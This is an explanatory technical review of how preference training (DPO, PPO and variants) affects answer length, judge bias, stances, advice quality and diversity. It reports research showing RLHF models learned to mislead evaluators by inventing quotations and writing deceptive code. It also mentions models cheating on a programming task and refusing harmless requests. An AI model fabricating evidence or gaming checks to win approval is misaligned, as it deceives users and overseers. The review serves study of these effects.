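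$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.0. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the shorter answer were the chosen one, the same change would raise the loss to 1.31.

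Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by training the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with the first set and fell to 40.6 with the second, with IFEval falling from 37.2 to 6.0. When they calculated the rewards from an equal number of tokens in each answer, the second set gave an average of 49.7, so most of the damage had come from summing the rewards over every token, as DPO normally does.

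However, the sum favors long chosen answers only if their tokens gain probability. In Zephyr, both the chosen and the rejected answers lost probability, which should have favored short chosen answers, so the sum can't fully explain why Zephyr's answers are long.

### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal and colleagues tested whether PPO only makes answers longer, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the reward scores of SFT and PPO answers within each group. If PPO had only increased length, the scores within a group would not have changed.

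| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain from PPO came from longer answers, and only 2% came from other improvements. The 2% is imprecise because few SFT and PPO answers were of similar length, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

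The last row comes from a run that replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length on WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5 and one of 156 tokens scored 1. LLM judges rated the resulting models about as highly as those trained with ordinary PPO.

PPO taught the model more than length. Singhal and colleagues also generated eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the model trained with PPO on length alone, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they trained on length without the penalty, the win rates were 53% and 51%.

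Park and colleagues found that DPO improves answers in ways other than making them longer. They added a penalty per token to the training objective, which let them compare models that wrote answers of the same average length but had moved different distances from the SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models that had moved further had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries of Reddit posts.

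On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, its answers kept getting longer but the win rate didn't improve. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers a little over half as long as ordinary DPO's. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly reports better results with answers 10 to 40% shorter than those of earlier methods.

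### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, calculate it from the judge's ordinary verdicts. Each verdict is a probability that the model's answer is better, and a logistic regression splits it into three parts:

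$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{a}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{b\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{c\,d_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's and the baseline's answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The number $d_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, which Dubois and colleagues estimate once from all the models on the leaderboard, and $c$ is how strongly that difficulty affects this model. The last step sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each prompt and averages the results.

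Suppose $a = -0.5$, $b = 0.8$, the prompt part is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length part is then 0.61, and the model has a 53% chance of winning. Without the length part, its chance is 38%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

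Lu and colleagues report that DPO raised the 13B Tülu 2 model's uncorrected win rate from 5.1% to 11.5% and its corrected win rate from 10.0% to 13.7%, so the correction reduced the gain from 6.4 points to 3.7. When they repeated the DPO training themselves, the correction reduced the gain only from 5.6 points to 5.0.

Tülu 3's gains of 19 to 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 are already corrected for length. The correction may have missed some of length's effect, but probably not enough to explain the whole gain. When Dubois and colleagues asked six models for detailed instead of concise answers, no model's corrected score changed by more than about 12 points.

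The correction doesn't adjust for other habits that a judge might favor, such as lists, bold text, a confident tone or wording like the judge's own. OpenAI models rated Tülu 3's preference data and also judged its AlpacaEval 2 answers, so DPO could have trained it towards biases shared by the rater and the judge. However, Dubois and colleagues found that a judge's bias towards its own answers was often smaller than the differences between models. For example, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

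The correction can also remove too much. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of the question, the regression may attribute some of that advantage to length.

### Do LLM judges reward style more than substance?

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compares an LLM judge's verdicts with results on 19 benchmarks that have answer keys, using models tested before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The first column of the table gives the SFT data. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares each answer with GPT-4's.

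| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score on Arena-Hard more than doubled for two of the three models, and none of the other three measures improved as much. All three models lost 1 to 2 points on knowledge, their changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer. Tülu 2 was also trained on UltraFeedback but kept its MMLU scores, so the loss of knowledge may depend on which tests are used.

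Feuer and colleagues then took the best model's answers, made them worse in one specific way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Drop in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| As short as possible, with every factual claim kept | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a sarcastic tone far more than a serious error. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected a single statement. A judge might also miss an error it would otherwise have penalized heavily.

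In another test, judges rated answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the edited answers, because a better model tends to do well on several criteria and a judge that favors an answer may rate it higher on all of them.

More recent work finds that the bias toward longer answers varies a lot between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares LLM judges with people in several languages. GPT-4o mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, but two smaller models favored them slightly less than people did. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models can also favor bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".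 *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human and LLM judges.

### When people approve of wrong answers

If people share some of these biases, preference training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing models before and after PPO on tasks with known answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model learned from people's choices.)

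In the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two different reward models, one learned from general Chatbot Arena votes and one from people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the programming task, another 7B model wrote Python programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the answers were correct, with a bonus for accuracy.

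| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after PPO, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong before and after PPO, so easier questions can't explain the change. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after PPO, since they used their full time on the reading task and wrote slightly more tests for the programs.

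One question was about what would happen if money went to open-access journals, and both models chose the same wrong answer. The SFT model gave a general argument about publishers' costs, while the PPO model invented quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In programming, PPO led to more tangled code with errors that were harder to spot, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

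Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward signal, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment made checking difficult because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in the three minutes allowed. Evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgment, not a model trained on preferences. The results apply best to questions that users can't easily check, which are often the questions they most need help with.

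Approval and correctness can also rise together. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators mark answers from a 72B model as acceptable or incorrect. DPO raised the score from 81.3% to 85.3% on reading comprehension and from 69.5% to 73.3% on logic and maths, but lowered it from 59.1% to 57.4% on role-play. GSM8K scores also rose after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

### Isn't a complete answer what users want?

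A preference for longer answers may be justified. A longer answer may cover more of the question, and headings can make it easier to use. InstructGPT's SFT model often avoided falsehoods by giving answers with little information, and after PPO many more of its answers were both true and informative. AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because people had shown similar preferences.

One way to separate a preference for completeness from a bias about length is to keep the content the same and change only the length. Feuer and colleagues tried to do this by instructing GPT-4o mini to shorten answers but keep every factual claim, although it may have cut useful explanation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths problems, where a short answer and a padded one can be equally correct. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher and some newer ones scored them lower, though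 padding does not affect whether an answer is right.

When people in *PRIMEAPE* called a pair of answers a tie and an LLM judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the extra text had made the longer answers more useful, people should have preferred them too. People also sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting.

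Penalizing length alone can make answers worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO, and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Without the penalty, training left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a reward model has several biases, so a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more can still gain it by sounding sure.

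## What happens to values, advice and variety of answers?

Benchmarks with answer keys don't measure which side a chat model takes on immigration, whether its advice deals with the user's problem, or how much its answers to the same question vary. Comparisons of checkpoints suggest that SFT sets most of a model's stances and that common preference data change them less. In one model family, DPO sharply reduced comforting but unhelpful advice, whereas SFT had not. Both stages can make answers less varied, and the loss from DPO seems to depend on how much variety remains after SFT.

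### SFT sets most of a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through both stages: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

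The model's value on a topic $T$ is the average probability of each stance $s$, and its drift $M_s$ is the change in that average over a training stage:

$$v(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[p(s\mid x,y,T)\right], \qquad M_s = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

If the average probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to 0.68, for example, the drift is 0.38.

For SFT, Bhatia and colleagues used either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances in their examples, although people usually choose these datasets to teach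 a model to follow instructions. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's dialogues. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

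where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. SimPO therefore compares average log-probabilities per token, and the chosen answer has to win by a margin $\gamma$. The table gives the drift after training on UltraFeedback, in the order neutral, support, oppose.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.05, +0.05, +0.01 | −0.10, +0.11, 0.00 | −0.18, +0.20, −0.01 |
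| DPO | −0.13, +0.07, +0.06 | −0.12, +0.02, +0.10 | −0.10, +0.01, +0.10 |
| SimPO | −0.10, +0.11, 0.00 | −0.17, +0.18, −0.01 | −0.24, +0.27, −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which understates them. SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration during SFT. The models also became less neutral in all nine cases. PPO and SimPO moved nearly all of the probability taken from neutral responses to support, while DPO, using the same preference data, moved most of it to opposition on two of the three topics.

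### What if the two answers take opposite sides?

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference stage changes stances so little because the two answers in a pair usually take the same side. They classified the answers in both datasets and found only minor differences in stance between chosen and rejected answers. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other the opposing answer was.

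With these pairs, DPO greatly changed the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration. Training the model to prefer the supportive answers raised support by 0.53. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it toward opposition, but opposition did not become its most common stance. (The paper reports 0.46 for this run but labels it as support, probably by mistake.) SimPO raised support by only 0.15 when the supportive answers were preferred. PPO changed support by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other.

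Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. PPO also trains only on answers the model generates, so if few of those answers oppose immigration, the reward model has few such answers to reward.

Their explanations for the other two algorithms are less convincing. They say that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen answer likely, but every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in the DPO gradient. They also say that SimPO stops changing the model once the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin $\gamma$. If so, a larger margin should produce more drift, yet changing $\gamma$ made little difference.

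The experiment still shows that preference optimization can change a model's stances if the two responses in each pair take different stances. The drift with UltraFeedback was small partly because of the dataset itself.

A comparison of much larger models also points to SFT. In a 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models. The SFT-only and production models refused harmless requests that looked harmful, gave unsafe answers and cheated on a programming task at similar rates. The production models had been through all of Gemini's later training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimization, and changes from different stages could have cancelled out. In Tülu 3, where the DPO checkpoint is available, DPO made the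 models more willing to answer both harmless requests that looked harmful and jailbreaks.

### Advice that comforts but doesn't help

Someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks a chatbot what to do first. A reply that tells the user to take time, lean on friends and remember that others care may be kind, but it leaves out filing for unemployment benefits and working out how long the money will last. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement, meaning that reassurance replaces the help the user asked for.

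A deletion test measures whether emotional support has displaced practical help. Two raters each imagine removing every purely supportive sentence and score what remains from 0 to 3. The score is 0 or 1 if a complete answer is left, 2 if the remainder is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. An average of 2 or more counts as displacement. A warm answer can pass if it also contains the practical help.

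Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios that differ in whether the user is distressed and whether some hard fact rules out the obvious answer. They tested the 7B OLMo 2 model on these scenarios before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO.

| Scenario | Number | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a hard constraint | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Hard constraint only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
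| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Distress only, where the user wants empathy | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

In the top row, the base model failed 34 of 65 scenarios. It still failed 34 after SFT, but only 9 after DPO, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$).

SFT appears to have changed the results on some scenarios, even though the overall scores before and after it were identical. Ariel and Laban used McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the two checkpoints got different results. Their $p$-value of 0.85 implies that about 28 scenarios changed, 14 in each direction. The base model's answers were also often incoherent, so it may have failed for different reasons than the SFT model.

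Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2, scored these answers. The judges are weaker on this measure than on the study's others, so Ariel and Laban scored a sample themselves, including 25 answers from each OLMo 2 checkpoint. Their averaged scores indicated displacement in 6 of the base model's answers, 8 of the SFT model's and 1 of the DPO model's. The sample deliberately included about equal numbers of answers that GPT-4.1 had and hadn't flagged, so these counts don't estimate the overall rates, but they support the conclusion that the improvement came with DPO.

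The bottom row of the table measures a different mistake, giving practical advice to someone who only wants to be heard. SFT greatly reduced the base model's failures, mostly because the model learned to reply to the user. DPO brought no further improvement, with 12 failures out of 35 compared with 11 after SFT. DPO may have taught the model to include practical help without teaching it to recognize when a person doesn't want any. That would fit preference data in which a judge rated answers for helpfulness.

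Length may also play a part, since a longer answer has more room for both advice and sympathy. Ariel and Laban rule out length as an explanation for the differences among the 18 finished models in their main study, but they don't report testing it for the OLMo 2 checkpoints.

Displacement also fell in two other model families, though neither comparison isolates the preference stage. In scenarios with both distress and a constraint, the rate fell from 46.2% in the base Qwen 2.5 7B to 12.3% in the chat version, which reflects all of its post-training. It fell from 29.2% to 12.3% between two releases of Mistral's 7B chat model, both already post-trained.

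Most of the strongest models in the main study rarely made this mistake. On the 130 scenarios with a hard constraint, human raters found no displacement in GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with a rate of 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. Both newer models still gave unwanted advice, each at a rate of 5.7%.

Goal displacement differs from sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a separate test, people rated 80 answers from eight finished models. They judged 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, and only 3 were both. DPO's effect on displacement in OLMo 2 therefore doesn't show its effect on sycophancy, and Ariel and Laban did not measure sycophancy at each stage.

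### PPO handled new tasks better but gave less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether preference training helps on unfamiliar prompts and how it affects the variety of answers. They fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA model on about 120,000 example summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on 64,000 human comparisons, and then trained the SFT model further with PPO. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

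GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the models had not seen in training. PPO beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat PPO. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so PPO kept its lead over SFT but adapted only about as well as the other two. The reward model adapted better. Its accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on news.

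On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. In a small human check, people preferred each of them to the reference 30% of the time, which is some reason for caution about the difference GPT-4 found.

For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues compared existing SFT and PPO models built on the same base model. Performance fell by about the same amount for both when they moved from prompts like their training data to those in AlpacaEval. PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's on prompts with several linked steps, such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. This suggests that preference training helps most when prompts are very different from the training data, although PPO had a large advantage on only one of the test sets.

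To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One measure counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. Another uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here $K$ is 16 and $e_i$ is the vector for summary $i$. If the average cosine between pairs is 0.9, the diversity $D$ is 0.1. A third measure uses a language model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

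PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less than SFT's in wording and meaning, but about as much on the measure of contradictions. PPO also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't have this effect, so the reward model can't be the only cause. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the variety of answers to general instructions, possibly because their measures work best on short texts.

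### Why a reward favors fewer answers

A model that maximizes only its average reward should always give the highest-scoring answer, since any other answer lowers the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point, and describes the KL penalty as a force that only opposes the pressure to concentrate on one answer. The exact solution of the PPO objective shows how the two balance. For any two answers to the same prompt,

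$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The difference in reward is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated, so when $\beta$ is small, even a slightly higher reward makes one answer much more likely than another. In this invented example, the SFT model gives four answers the same probability.

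| Answer | Reward | SFT model | Ideal model, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 30% | 66% | 99.3% |
| B | 0.9 | 25% | 27% | 24% | 0.7% |
| C | 0.8 | 25% | 25% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| D | 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Users might be almost as happy with B as with A, but at $\beta = 0.02$ they would hardly ever see B. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer the reference model could give remains possible under the penalty, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But the table shows that an answer can remain possible and still almost never appear. The same applies to DPO, which has the same ideal solution.

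If two answers have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. So if SFT has made a good answer rare, preference optimization under this formula does not make it more common relative to other answers with the same reward.

Human annotators may contribute to the loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss to typicality bias, their tendency to prefer familiar text. Suppose the reward includes a term $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that favors typical answers, and two answers are otherwise equally good. The ideal model then raises each one's reference probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ before rescaling. With $\alpha=\beta$, a 90:10 split between the answers becomes 81:1, so the familiar answer's share grows from 90% to almost 99%.

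The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty preserves more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. When they raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to as high as 1.0, the summaries generally became worse and less varied. They don't explain why, but the formula describes a perfectly optimized model, and a real PPO run may produce a quite different one.

### How much variety does each stage remove?

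*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on variety in the model's next-token predictions and in its complete answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of complete answers from the 7B Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used the same Sentence-BERT measure, leaving out any reasoning before the final answer. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

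| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining after SFT in the Think model, and more than a third in the Instruct model. The answers used to train the Think model during SFT came from only two other models, which may be why its own answers became so similar. The Instruct model started from the Think SFT checkpoint and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety, but DPO then removed most of that gain.

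Karouzos and colleagues think DPO had little effect on the Think model because there was little variety left to remove. This is plausible, but the Think and Instruct models also had different preference data. The Instruct model had about 60,000 more pairs, including longer conversations and pairs that GPT models had judged. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the earlier SFT from the effect of the preference data.

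Variety in wording often persisted or increased while variety in meaning fell. The fall was large in fiction, where Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score to estimate the number of effectively different stories among 16 attempts. The score is 1 if all the texts are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both finished models, so a reader who asked for several stories would get very similar ones. An LLM judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

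Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again using only correct answers. Over the whole of post-training, less than 10% of the drop on HumanEval remained among correct programs, compared with 57 to 64% on maths and 83% on IFEval. So the models mostly lost variety among wrong programs on code, while most of the loss on IFEval was among answers that followed the instructions.

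Losing correct alternatives matters when people sample a model repeatedly and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this kind of voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to the Think model's. That gap exaggerates the effect of lost variety, because the Think model was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and so had less room to improve. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems give a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

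On contested topics, a model whose answers vary less may also take the same side more often. Karouzos and colleagues also used PRISM, from which Bhatia and colleagues took their questions, and found that the Instruct model's answers to the same question contradicted each other less often after post-training. An average stance can hide this change. For example, one model might support a policy in half of its answers to each question, while another always supports it on half of the questions and always opposes it on the rest. Both have the same average, but a user who repeats a question to the second model will never get the opposing view.

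## How far does the gain depend on the data and the algorithm?

Preference optimization can easily make a model worse. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback in eleven separate runs, using four algorithms with various settings. Eight runs lowered the checkpoint's average test score of 55.7, one left it unchanged and two raised it.

The data and the training settings usually matter more than the choice between DPO and its variants. Having the model write new answers during training also tends to help, although one recent experiment found the opposite.

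### Eleven runs on the same data

| Algorithm | β | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 10 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
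| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO produced both the best score and the worst. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big]$$

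where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from ordinary DPO and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Ordinary DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over an answer's tokens, whereas this version averages them. In the earlier example, every token of a 400-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected one gained 0.05 in log-probability, and ordinary DPO rewarded the longer answer twice as much. With length-normalized DPO and $\beta = 5$, both rewards are 0.25 and the loss stays at 0.69.

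Dividing by length also changes the scale of $\beta$. On a 300-token answer, a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as about 0.017 in ordinary DPO. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, and that seems to have lowered the scores here. With three passes at the same learning rate, the average rose from 46.8 to 55.7 as $\beta$ went from 2 to 15. SimPO also averages over tokens, but it has no reference model, and both of its runs scored below 53.

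Lambert and colleagues concluded that length-normalized DPO worked best and used it for the finished models. The comparison was uneven, though, because they tried six settings of length-normalized DPO and only one of ordinary DPO. Cutting the training from three passes to one raised the length-normalized score by 3.9 points, but they never ran ordinary DPO for one pass. When both methods used three passes and the same learning rate, the best length-normalized run led by only 0.5 points.

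Changing the random seed moved the final 8B SFT model's average score by at most 0.3 points, so differences of four to ten points must come from the settings. A half-point lead is less certain, because Lambert and colleagues report no repeats of these runs and DPO scores may vary more between seeds than SFT scores do.

### How Lambert and colleagues made the preference pairs

Most of the pairs came from a three-step process adapted from the method behind UltraFeedback. The first step was to collect prompts. Some had been used in SFT, others came from the same sources but had not been used, and the rest came from elsewhere, including UltraFeedback. About 65,500 prompts were also made by adding constraints like those in IFEval to older instructions.

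Next, they drew four models at random from a pool for each prompt and had each write an answer. For some prompts, one answer came from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which made the pair on-policy. In the finished 8B mix, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (7%) are labeled on-policy.

GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5. As described earlier, the answer with the highest average rating became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the lower-rated ones. If four answers average 4.75, 4.5, 3.5 and 2, the first is always chosen, but the gap between it and the rejected answer could be as small as 0.25 or as large as 2.75.

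### Which changes to the data helped?

Lambert and colleagues then varied the data and looked at the average over their development tests.

| Change to the preference data | Result after DPO |
|---|---|
| More unique prompts | Higher scores on several tests |
| 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000, from the same prompts | About the same average |
| 100,000 prompts that SFT had not used, instead of 100,000 that it had | Slightly higher |
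| Some answers from the SFT model, instead of all from other models | Higher |
| Five different judges on the same 10,000 prompts | 56.6 to 57.3 |
| New answers and ratings for the prompts of existing datasets | Higher than with the original pairs |
| The best mix instead of UltraFeedback | +1.8 at 8B, +3.3 at 70B |
| Extra maths or code pairs | No gain in maths or code, slightly lower average |

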